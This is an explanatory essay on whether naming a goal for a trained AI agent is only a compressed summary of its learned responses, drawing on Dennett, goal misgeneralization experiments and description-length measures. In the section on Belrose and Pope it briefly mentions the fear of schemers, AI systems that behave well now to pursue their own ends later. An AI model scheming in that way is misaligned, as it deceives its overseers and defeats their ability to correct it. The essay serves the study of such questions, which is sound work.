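# Goal attribution as a summary of an AI system's learned responses

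## Two ways to describe what a trained agent does

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what a system does by naming a goal. People do this with one another, with dogs, with thermostats and, increasingly, with AI systems. They say that a chess program "wants" to keep its queen, or that a coding agent "is trying" to make the tests pass. Such a remark can mean that the system contains a goal that drives its behaviour. It can also mean, more modestly, that training has left the system with many learned responses to its input, and that "it wants X" is a convenient summary of them. The modest reading comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Whether it is right matters in practice, because people rely on goal attribution to predict how an AI system will act in untested circumstances.

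### Training, and what it leaves open

An agent's policy is the full rule, whether or not anyone knows it, that determines what the agent does given what it observes. Developers of modern AI systems produce this policy through training rather than writing it by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and a training procedure sets those values. In training on examples, the procedure compares the network's output for each input with the desired output, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward instead of desired outputs. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and the procedure adjusts the parameters so that actions that brought more reward become more likely in similar circumstances.

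Either way, the procedure scores only behaviour, and only on inputs that come up during training. A feature is a property of the input that a trained system can respond to, such as a colour, a word or a direction, and a network can score well by responding to any feature that happens to go with success. What the policy does with inputs outside the training data is its generalization, which training often does not fully determine. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data and still disagree on a later test. Which one the developers get depends on the network's built-in bias towards some functions over others, and partly on luck, since the parameters start from random values.

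*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training set-up "underspecified" if it can return many predictors that score equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. It documents such predictors behaving very differently once in use, in fields from medical imaging to language processing. Chance differences in training still affect how language models behave. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares versions of a small language model that differed only in the random seed of their original training. Researchers taught each version the same facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two of those facts. The weakest version got 30% right and the strongest 54%.

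A policy can score almost perfectly in training and still have learned the wrong habit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. Let α be the fraction of training mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and let 1 be the highest possible score in any maze. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in the ordinary mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average score is at most α below the best policy's. Real training never finds the exact optimum. If it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the corner-running policy. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand, a mouse that scores within a thousandth of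 the best average may still ignore the cheese entirely.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often, which depends on the network's inductive biases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in experiments that training prevented the error more often, though not always, when it kept selecting the mazes where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible performance.

### An agent on a five-by-five grid

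Suppose an agent moves on an open five-by-five grid with one yellow square. At each turn it steps up, down, left or right, and wherever the two are placed, it walks to the yellow square by a shortest route. The agent and the yellow square can be placed on different squares in 25 × 24 = 600 ways, so the policy amounts to a table with 600 entries, which an observer could write out in full. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on a language model that has to walk to a goal square on similar grids, which vary in size and number of obstacles.

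A feature-response description explains behaviour with rules of the form "when this feature is present, this action becomes likely". Four rules are enough for the grid agent: step right if yellow is anywhere to the right, left if it is anywhere to the left, up if it is straight above, and down if it is straight below. These rules include only where the colour is and which way to step, not arriving at it.

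A goal description explains the same behaviour by saying that the agent chooses whatever would bring about a stated outcome, given what it can detect and do. Here the description is one sentence: the agent chooses moves that get it to the yellow square in the fewest steps. To predict a move from this, an observer has to find the yellow square and check which moves bring the agent closer. In 200 of the 600 arrangements, the agent and the yellow square share a row or a column, and only one move brings the agent closer. In the other 400 they share neither, and two moves are equally good, so the goal doesn't determine which one the agent makes, whereas under the four rules it always moves sideways first. If "sideways first" is added to the goal, the two descriptions agree in every arrangement.

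Both describe behaviour, and neither depends on what the network looks like inside. They are equally accurate on the 600 arrangements, but they may differ in description length, the number of bits it takes to state a rule together with all its exceptions.

### Dennett's three stances

The idea that one machine can be described in several ways is much older than deep learning. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. One could take the physical stance and use the laws of physics to trace the machine's electrical state forward. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, except for predicting breakdowns, such as what happens when the computer is unplugged. One could instead take the design stance, which means reading the program and assuming that every part does its job. Dennett thought the best chess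 programs of 1971 were already too complex for this, even for the people who wrote them. A human opponent does better to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, and expecting the computer to make it.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives a simple recipe for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The prediction is that the agent will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. Applied to the grid, the recipe yields an agent that believes yellow is three squares to the right and desires to be there, and so steps right. The four feature-response rules are closer to the design stance, although nobody designed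 them.

Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, no further fact inside the head separates real believers from things it is merely useful to treat as believers. Dennett himself raises the objection that a lectern in a lecture hall could then pass for a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. Dennett replies that the description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and made up the belief and the desire to match. With animals and chess computers, however, the intentional stance gives people predictions they have no other practical way of getting.

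That answer seems to make belief depend on how ignorant the observer is, and Dennett resists this too. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from particle physics alone. They would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares of General Motors. Anyone may decline to take the intentional stance, but how well it works for those who take it is an objective fact. Dennett accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires might fit a person about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which set is true.

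### The thesis

In 2024 two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, applied this line of thought to trained AI systems. They were arguing against the fear that training will produce schemers, systems that behave well now so that they can pursue their own ends later. They believed this fear rested on a mistaken picture of goals. On their account, an AI has no true underlying goal. It learns contextually activated heuristics, rules of thumb that switch on in particular circumstances, and people may or may not attribute to it a goal that compactly explains its behaviour. The attribution comes after the behaviour, even when the AI attributes the goal to itself.

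Belrose and Pope call this position goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals only categorises patterns of behaviour. Its opposite is goal realism, the view that goals come first and explain the behaviour they produce. Belrose and Pope count Dennett as a reductionist. That is fair with regard to hidden inner goals, but "only" goes further than Dennett did, because he held that an observer who misses the pattern misses something real.

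*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, describes a robot with a circuit that might be one of these heuristics. The circuit makes the robot more likely to grab whenever rubbish appears near the centre of its field of view, and reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit if grabbing rubbish brings reward. The essay also uses the word "motivations", even for a tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code, but only to model a system's inputs and outputs, without implying anything about the mechanisms inside. So one can talk about a system's goals without being a goal realist.

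### A wrong goal or a learned correlation

The choice of description matters most in goal misgeneralization, when an agent keeps its skills in a novel situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then moved it to mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent could still navigate, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. In mazes where the red line did not block the path, it went for the gem 89% of the time. If the designers had wanted an agent that seeks lines, they had instead trained one that seeks yellow things.

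That last sentence describes the behaviour in terms of a wrong goal. It is just as easy to describe it in terms of a correlation. Yellow marked the reward's location throughout training, and the agent learned to walk towards yellow. Langosco and colleagues themselves compare such cases to image classifiers that rely on unreliable features. Shah and colleagues' definition, which they credit in part to the intentional stance, fits either description. It requires only that one can view the behaviour as performing some task well, not that the network represents a goal.

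In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the reason for the apparent preference for yellow. They rebuilt the maze at a fixed size of five by five and trained more than 1,000 agents, changing only the random seed within each batch. In the first batch of 100, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line instead.

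The way the network receives the image explains that at least in part, whereas a liking for yellow does not. The network receives three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training does not determine which. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave a new batch of agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice there accounted for 56% of the variation in whether it preferred the yellow gem to a red line. The rest is unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and no simple explanation based on channels accounts for that.

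I doubt this result is a problem for a goal realist, because "this agent seeks whatever is bright in the green channel" is also a goal description, and a better one than "this agent seeks yellow". The experiment corrected the feature, which descriptions of goals and of learned responses both have to name. The agent on the open grid may likewise be responding to red light alone, and since yellow always contains red, none of the 600 arrangements would reveal it.

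The two kinds of description may still lead to different predictions in other situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches through possible continuations for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up its move in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second goes on completing rows. Dennett had made a similar point about a mouse that has learned to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the bar is moved an inch further away, a rule about bodily movements predicts that the mouse will jab at empty air, whereas someone who thinks the mouse is trying to get food would expect it to take a fifth step.

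A defender of rules can reply that the rule was badly chosen, and that a better one, "if the bar is still ahead, step forward", also predicts the fifth step. So a goal description may never predict anything that a well-chosen list of learned responses does not. If it sometimes does, when is it worth using?

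## When a goal is the shorter description

One reason to name a goal is that it saves words. "It goes to the yellow square by the shortest route" takes one line, while a table of what the grid agent does in every arrangement takes 600. The saving shrinks the more often the description is wrong, because an exact account of what the agent does must also list the exceptions. Description length is the combined length, in bits, of the description and its exceptions.

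### Counting a rule and its exceptions

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of four equally likely actions takes two bits, and picking one of n takes log₂ n. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) writes the total description length as L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to state the data to a receiver who already has the model.

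Gładziejewski's example is the string 0110111001101110. Copying it out takes 16 bits. The rule "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits, leaving aside the instruction to repeat, but gets ten digits wrong. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two wrong. With one bit added per mistake, the totals are 12 and 10 bits, so the longer rule has the lower total, and both totals are lower than the 16 bits for copying.

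One bit per mistake is too few, though, because the receiver has to know which digits are wrong, and picking out one of 16 positions takes 4 bits. The eight-digit rule then takes 8 + 8 = 16 bits and saves nothing. "Repeat 01101110 twice", which is not among Gładziejewski's candidates, reproduces the string perfectly in 8 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No program can compute that length in general, so an observer can seldom be sure that the shortest description proposed so far is the shortest possible.

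Under an ideal code, a description's length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so Bayesian comparisons of goals and response rules involve the same trade-off between simplicity and fit.

### Dennett's bar codes

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used this kind of count to explain what it takes for a pattern to exist. He printed six pictures of 900 dots each, all made by the same program. The program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which made five black bars. It then added a little noise to some pictures and a lot to others. The bars are almost perfect in one picture, while nobody could tell another from random dots.

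Sending a picture dot by dot, as a bit map, takes 900 bits. A nearly clean picture takes far fewer, because the sender can describe the bars and then list the exceptions ("except dots 57, 88..."). Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as describing the bars saves. By this criterion the bars are not a real pattern in that picture, even though the program started from them.

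Dennett points out that a general code needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and there are so many of these that an average name is about as long as the bit map. Naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter therefore doesn't really compress them. Similarly, "It wants to do exactly what it does" is a short description of an agent, but the receiver also needs the whole table of the agent's responses to predict anything from it.

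Whether a pattern seems to be present can depend on how efficiently its exceptions are described, which is a good reason for Dennett's criterion to allow any description at all. Identifying one of 900 dots takes about 9.8 bits, so a list of wrong dots gets as long as the bit map at around 92 entries, or 10% of the picture. Two of Dennett's pictures have 25% noise. If that means a quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, listing them would take about 2,200 bits. A better code gives the number of wrong dots and then identifies which set of that size is the right one. That takes about 735 bits, which leaves 165 to describe the bars before the total reaches the bit map's 900.

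People often don't need an exact copy. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on plain bars and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule fails only 5% of the time. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones replies that his simple rule is quick to use, allows more bets and makes just as much money. Dennett considers both patterns real and thinks the choice between them depends on how easy each is to apply and how dangerous mistakes are.

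Dennett carries this over to people. Jones and Brown now interpret a woman called Ella, and their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree on most things, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she kills herself, Dennett argues, Jones may treat the error as noise, just as Brown does after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Both accounts could be compact and reliable over the long run. That is hard to accept when a description is meant to give warning. Missing a suicide adds as many bits to a description as missing a dinner order, so a short description of an AI system with very few exceptions can still be wrong in the one case that matters.

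### Gliders and chess in the Game of Life

Dennett's other main example, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, has patterns that nobody would find by looking, unlike the bar-code pictures, where a person can see the pattern. The game runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off. This rule predicts everything that happens on the grid, without error.

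Some arrangements of cells nevertheless behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one step further along the diagonal every four ticks. Someone who tracks gliders can skip most of the cell-by-cell work, but their predictions hold only if nothing gets in the way. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and other parts, using about 10¹³ cells, and have it play chess. An observer who recognises it as a chess player can then predict its next move by working out the best one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

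Here the intentional stance saves an enormous amount of work, even though the physics is fully known. But Dennett compares the goal description with a complete calculation of every cell. Someone who thinks that goals abbreviate learned responses would compare it with a description of those responses, which is much shorter than the full calculation.

### The bit count for the grid agent

An observer can do the same calculation for the agent on the open grid. Specifying one of four possible actions takes 2 bits, so a full table covering all 600 arrangements takes 600 × 2 = 1,200 bits.

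The length of the goal description has to be assumed, so suppose that the goal and its planner, the part that turns a goal and a situation into an action, take 100 bits together, including "sideways first". Each entry in the table takes 2 bits, so a table of 50 entries is just as long. Somebody who has seen the agent in only 30 arrangements can write them all out in 60 bits, and naming the goal saves nothing. Beyond 50 arrangements the goal description is shorter, and over all 600 it saves 1,100 bits. Without "sideways first", it would need another bit in each of the 400 arrangements where two moves are equally good, for a total of almost 500 bits, which is still less than the table's 1,200.

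If the agent sometimes does something else, the observer has to correct the prediction for each exception. Identifying the arrangement takes log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2 bits, and specifying which of the other three moves the agent makes takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 more. Each exception therefore takes about 10.8 bits, so 1,100 bits are enough for about 100 exceptions. Under this simple code, naming the goal saves bits as long as the agent departs from it in no more than about a sixth of the arrangements. The better code from the bar-code example, which specifies all the exceptions together as a set, raises the limit to about 310 exceptions. Naming the goal would then shorten the description even if the agent acted against it in half of all arrangements.

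The four feature-response rules, one for each direction in which yellow may lie, describe the agent as accurately as the goal does. They mention only one colour and four directions, and using them doesn't involve distances or comparing moves. We again stipulate a length, here 40 bits, which makes the rules 60 bits shorter than the goal.

Feature-response rules also compress behaviour, so a goal description should be compared with them. Showing that the goal is shorter than the full table is easy and proves little, because nobody who doubts the goal was proposing to use the table. On the open grid the rules are shorter by only 60 bits, enough to list five exceptions but not six. If the rules failed in six more arrangements than the goal did, the goal would be the shorter description. This can happen on grids with walls, where stepping towards the target may not bring the agent closer.

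The result also depends on the language the observer uses for the descriptions. If that language already has a short word for "the move that starts a shortest route", describing the goal might take fewer than 40 bits. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is. That amount hardly matters for large datasets, but for a grid with 600 entries it could easily be more than 60 bits.

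The length of a description also depends on what the receiver already knows. Suñé and Martínez (2021) base their criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given some other information. People have practised predicting one another from goals all their lives, so a message to them can be as short as "it wants the yellow square", with no description of the planner. This may help explain why goals come to mind so readily, but it doesn't show that the goal is the shorter description, since people also know what it means to step towards something, and "it steps towards yellow" is just as short.

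### One variable in place of many links

The grid agent has one kind of target and one kind of response to it. A goal might be the shorter description when many different cues lead to many different actions. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, make this kind of argument, and Andrew Whiten uses thirst as an example.

Going hours without water, eating dry food, eating salty food and sitting in the sun each make an animal more likely to drink a lot, walk to the pond, press a lever for water and put up with a bitter taste. Linking each of these four causes directly to each of the four responses takes 4 × 4 = 16 links. If each cause instead affects a single intervening variable, thirst, and thirst affects each response, 4 + 4 = 8 links are enough.

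Connecting N cues directly to M responses takes N × M links, while connecting them through a single variable takes N + M, so the variable saves (N − 1)(M − 1) − 1 links. With two cues and two responses, both descriptions need four links. With four of each, the variable halves the count from 16 to 8, but with only one response it adds a link. The variable also makes the description less flexible. If dry food made the animal press the lever but not drink, no single quantity called thirst would capture that, and the observer would have to add an exception.

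In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober connects this economy with prediction. His main example is experiments in which Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The subordinate preferred food behind an opaque barrier, where the dominant could not see it, but had no such preference when the barrier was transparent. It was also more willing to go for food if the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide it, even when a different dominant had watched.

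One explanation is that the subordinate forms beliefs about what its rival has seen. Sober's version of this has two adjustable numbers: the probability that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the rival saw it, and the probability if it believes the rival did not. The alternative is that the subordinate has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, and Sober's version of that has six. The version with six will fit the data better simply because it has more numbers to adjust.

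Sober uses the Akaike Information Criterion to decide whether the better fit justifies the extra numbers. A model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the data when its numbers are set to their best-fitting values, minus the count of those numbers. The model with six numbers has four more than the other, so it must make the data more than e⁴ ≈ 55 times as probable to get the higher score. Under fairly general assumptions, the score estimates how well a model fitted to old data will predict new data of the same kind. A simple description can therefore predict better than a complicated one, even if the simple one is known to be false.

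Sober does not calculate the scores for the real experiments, and his count omits part of each explanation. He assumes that the circumstances completely determine what the subordinate believes, so neither model needs adjustable numbers for the links from the cues to the beliefs. In the thirst example, the corresponding links, from the cues to thirst, are four of the eight links.

### When behaviour rules use a variable too

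Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that simplicity is no reason to believe chimpanzees read minds. They point out that a chimpanzee can only judge that a rival has seen the food by noticing something observable, such as that the rival was present and facing it. That observation is enough to predict what the rival will do. If Joe watched the experimenters hide the food and Mary did not, a chimpanzee can expect Joe to go after it and Mary not to, without any idea of seeing or knowing. A theory that also credits the chimpanzee with beliefs about seeing still needs the observable category, so it has more parts.

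Povinelli and Vonk think chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to make predictions, rather than learning each link separately. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) names non-mental variables that would unify the observations as well as a mental one does. "Direct line of gaze" covers barriers, hiding places and a hand held over a fearful grin. "Detection" also covers sounds, and it doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. The saving from N × M to N + M is therefore a reason to posit an intermediate variable, but that variable need not be a mental state. The grid agent's rules have such a variable, the direction of the yellow square.

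Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, proposes a test that could tell these explanations apart. He observes that data on one kind of response cannot show whether anything intervenes between the stimulus and the response, but data on two kinds might. His test uses experiments in which chimpanzees could steal food through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and through a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. If one belief about being noticed controls both choices, a chimpanzee that picks the opaque tunnel should also be more likely to pick the quiet trapdoor in the same circumstances. If it has learned two separate rules, its choice of tunnel should not help predict its choice of trapdoor.

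Andrews replies that a chimpanzee trying to avoid detection would show the same correlation. That seems right, so the test can detect a shared variable without establishing what kind it is. Detecting one still helps when comparing summaries, because a shared variable distinguishes a unified description from a list.

Povinelli and Vonk propose a different experiment. A chimpanzee puts its head in two buckets and finds that it can see through the blue one but not the red one. Later it sees people wearing the buckets for the first time. If it begs only from the person in the blue bucket, it must be drawing on its own experience of seeing, because it has never observed how others behave in the buckets. Andrews objects to a version with goggles, arguing that the animal may only have learned that it cannot do things while wearing the opaque pair, and may expect the same of others. The two sides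 nearly agree by this point. Andrews quotes a 2007 paper that Povinelli co-wrote as accepting that an animal posits a mental variable if it groups outwardly different behaviours by the mental state that causes them. A behaviour rule abstract enough to cover every case may differ from mind-reading in little more than name.

### Whether brevity makes the parts real

A variable can be useful without being real. In *Using Causal Models to Think about Mindreading*, Clatterbuck makes the related point that the Akaike score and similar criteria help explain the advantages of intervening variables but provide no way to test for them.

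The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has raised the general form of this problem for Dennett, who treats a high-level model as a compressed version of a system's detailed behaviour and concludes that the behaviour contains a pattern. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse argues that the practice of data scientists undermines this justification. A model has parts of its own, and successful compression doesn't settle which of them exist in the system. Suppose two programs sort lists by different methods and always produce the same output. If an observer records only the inputs and outputs, the shorter program is the better compression, even if the machine is running the longer one.

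The grid agent is in the same position. Its network might compare the distances that would result from different moves, or it might respond to the direction of yellow, and the 600 entries would be identical. The rules would be 60 bits shorter in both cases. This is a problem for goal realists, who might take a compact goal description as evidence of a goal inside the network, and equally for anyone who takes a compact list of rules as evidence that the network contains those rules as separate heuristics. Belrose and Pope's claim that training produces contextually activated heuristics is partly about what is inside the network, so it needs evidence other than description length.

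McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, raises another objection to compression. Suppose a structure in the world produces a pattern in a set of data, and describing that pattern is the shortest way to describe the data. If the structure stays the same but the other causes around it change, then with suitable noise a different pattern will give the shorter description, even one that corresponds to no structure at all. Similarly, an agent's inner goal could keep operating unchanged while other influences produced so many exceptions that naming the goal no longer shortened the description of the agent's behavior. McAllister concludes that all patterns in data have an equal claim to reality. That conclusion doesn't help with prediction, since Jones and Brown could not make money from a pattern that does no better than chance.

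The best answer to Millhouse is that Dennett's view never required the parts of the model to be parts of the machine. Dennett rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears in the structures of the brain, and he illustrates why with another set of pictures. He scattered black dots around five centres, more thinly farther out, with no edges. A simple program then repeatedly picked a small strip of dots at random and turned the whole strip to its majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step printed bars. A goal could be visible in an agent's behaviour in the same way. If naming the goal shortens the description of the behaviour, the behaviour has that pattern, however the pattern arises.

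That defends the goal as a summary without claiming anything about the mechanism. To assess the mechanism, one can use a proposal from Millhouse's later paper, "Really Real Patterns", which takes into account the work of interpretation. To treat a physical system as having certain parts, an observer must translate its physical states into the states of a model. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Research Brief* on the paper, Millhouse holds that the more complex this translation must be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. For the grid agent, the observer would have to record the network's internal activity as well as its steps. If a short formula turned that activity into the distance to yellow after each possible move, the planner would be a fair description of the network's internal workings as well as its behavior. If the formula had to be nearly as long as the 1,200-bit table,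 most of the planner's structure would come from the observer's translation rather than from the network.

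## Measuring whether a goal or a response rule fits better

The bit counts for the grid agent relied on assumed lengths for the goal and the rules. Formal measures replace such assumptions with a calculation on recorded behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with response rules. A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares a goal with random action.

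### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues divide descriptions of a system into two classes. A device description maps what the system has received and done so far to its next action, possibly with some randomness. An agent description combines a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with the assumption that the system mostly does whatever makes the total highest. A device description fits a falling stone better, because Newton's laws predict its path directly, while a goal of reaching the ground leaves the curve of the path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the agent description "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

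Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network proposes moves directly from the board position, and it plays well even without the program's usual search through possible continuations. It is purely reactive, yet describing it as a device mostly means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a goal can be the better description of a system that does no explicit search. However, using the short description to predict the network's moves requires working out good moves, and the predictions are right only to the extent that the network finds those moves too.

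To compare the two classes, let x be the inputs a system received and y the actions it took. Each device gives those actions some probability. Averaging over all devices, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, gives M_d(y|x), the probability of the actions if the system is a device. The same average over utility functions gives M_g(y|x). If the two classes start out equally probable, Bayes' rule yields

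P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x)).

The results are easier to read as negative logarithms of M_d and M_g. These are description lengths under an ideal code, so the better description has the smaller number. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

Real agents make mistakes, so the formula for agents includes an error rate ε. At each step the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly between ties, and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. Because ε is unknown, the calculation averages the probability of the agent's actions over all values of ε from 0 to 1. For an agent that makes the single best move at each of T steps, this average is 1/(T + 1). Twenty perfect steps therefore have a negative log probability of ln 21 ≈ 3.0, compared with 20 × ln 4 ≈ 27.7 if each move were a random guess among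 four.

### Seven scores on a grid with balloons

In the experiment, a triangle moves around a walled grid that contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The experimenters chose its steps, so its behaviour did not come from training. A device can respond only to what is in the cell directly ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons) and which of the four moves it made last, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are 4²⁴, or roughly 280 trillion, such devices. The agents have only four possible goals, one per balloon, but the calculation assumes that they know where they are and which moves are best from every square.

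| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changed balloons on the way, if an agent must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Changed balloons on the way, if an agent may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
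| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Going straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description (e^6.85 ≈ 940), while circling is almost 300 million times as probable under the device description. The devices learn a separate habit for each context as they go. A move that has followed a context k times in n visits has probability (k + 1)/(n + 4) on the next visit, so the probability of making the same move on all of the first six visits is 1/84. A loop of four squares would pass through four contexts six or seven times each, giving a total negative natural log probability of about 18.

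Guessing is a useful baseline for these figures. Its loss over 25 steps is 34.7, so the description based on wanting a balloon predicts the circling worse than guessing does. Over the 100 random steps, guessing has a loss of 138.6, and both descriptions do worse. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but only because the device description has a slightly lower loss than the other.

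The wall-follower is a less clear case than its scores suggest, because the four goals tested did not include avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues argue that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" makes that goal unnecessary, but the experiment compared the rule with wanting a balloon, an unlikely explanation of its behavior.

For the triangle that changed balloons, the better description depends on whether an agent may change its goal. If the goal must stay the same throughout, the trip looks very inefficient and the device description is better by 28 units. When Orseau and colleagues allow the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), the agent description is better by 34 units. Allowing changes adds a penalty of at most about ln(t + 1) for an agent that never switches. The allowance is reasonable because people do change their minds, but each switch adds to the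 penalty, so the agent description would lose its advantage if the agent switched constantly.

### Giving the rules a fair chance

These devices are a weak alternative to compare a goal against. They can respond only to the cell ahead, so none of them could follow even the rule "step right if yellow is anywhere to the right". The agents, meanwhile, are given a perfect map and a planner, with no penalty for either.

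The same formulas give a different result for the agent on the open five-by-five grid if its devices can respond to the direction of the yellow square. Suppose an observer sees one move in each of the 600 arrangements, and a device can distinguish eight directions (left, right, up, down and the four diagonals). The device description then comes to about 89 units. The goal of reaching yellow comes to about 284, nearly all of it from the 400 arrangements with two equally good moves. Adding "sideways first" to the goal reduces its total to about 6, plus the units needed to state the addition.

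If the agent instead split evenly between equally good moves, the device description would come to about 356 and the goal description would still come to 284. The devices would have to learn, separately for each diagonal, that two of the four moves are common and the other two never happen, while the goal predicts this in advance. So the goal fits better when the agent varies among equally good means, although the rules fit better when it has a fixed habit. Such variety is close to what people mean when they say that an agent cares about the result and not the route.

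### A device with a planner inside

Hand-picked classes make the verdict depend on who picked them. In principle, an observer can avoid this by including every device that a computer program can describe and weighting a program of ℓ bits by 2^−ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more. Orseau and colleagues point out that one such program is an interpreter, which reads any utility function and works out what an agent with that function would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, then every agent whose utility function takes ℓ bits is also a device of about ℓ + c bits. The device account can therefore trail the agent account by at most c bits, no matter how long the observation lasts.

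This partly supports goal reductionism, because no behaviour can make the agent description's advantage over the best input-output rule grow without limit. But the device that keeps the gap bounded has a goal and a planner written into it, and it counts as a device only because any program that turns inputs into actions does. The thesis about learned responses concerns feature-response rules, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse a list of those can do than the agent description. The constant can also be large. With an interpreter of 100 bits, the odds could still favour the agent description by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

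The theorem also doesn't account for computing time, and an interpreter that plans afresh at every step could be extremely slow. A "speed prior" gives less weight to slow programs, which greatly weakens the limit. But it creates the opposite problem, where almost anything might be classified as an agent because agents' planning time still isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by changing an agent's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. There is no argument for choosing that particular penalty, and it penalizes complicated but sensible goals as heavily as contrived ones.

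A trivial goal, such as a utility function with the same value everywhere, is consistent with all behaviour because it makes every action optimal. But under the formula, it predicts behaviour no better than guessing, since each of four equally good actions gets a probability of at most a quarter.

The treatment of mistakes is a more serious weakness. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is trying to win but often misses the best move, and the errors are not evenly spread over the other legal moves. The player falls for some traps repeatedly but hardly ever gives away a queen for nothing. Under the intentional stance, we explain such errors by attributing limited or false beliefs to the player. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' theory allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its surroundings, but the agents in the experiment have a perfect model and err at random.

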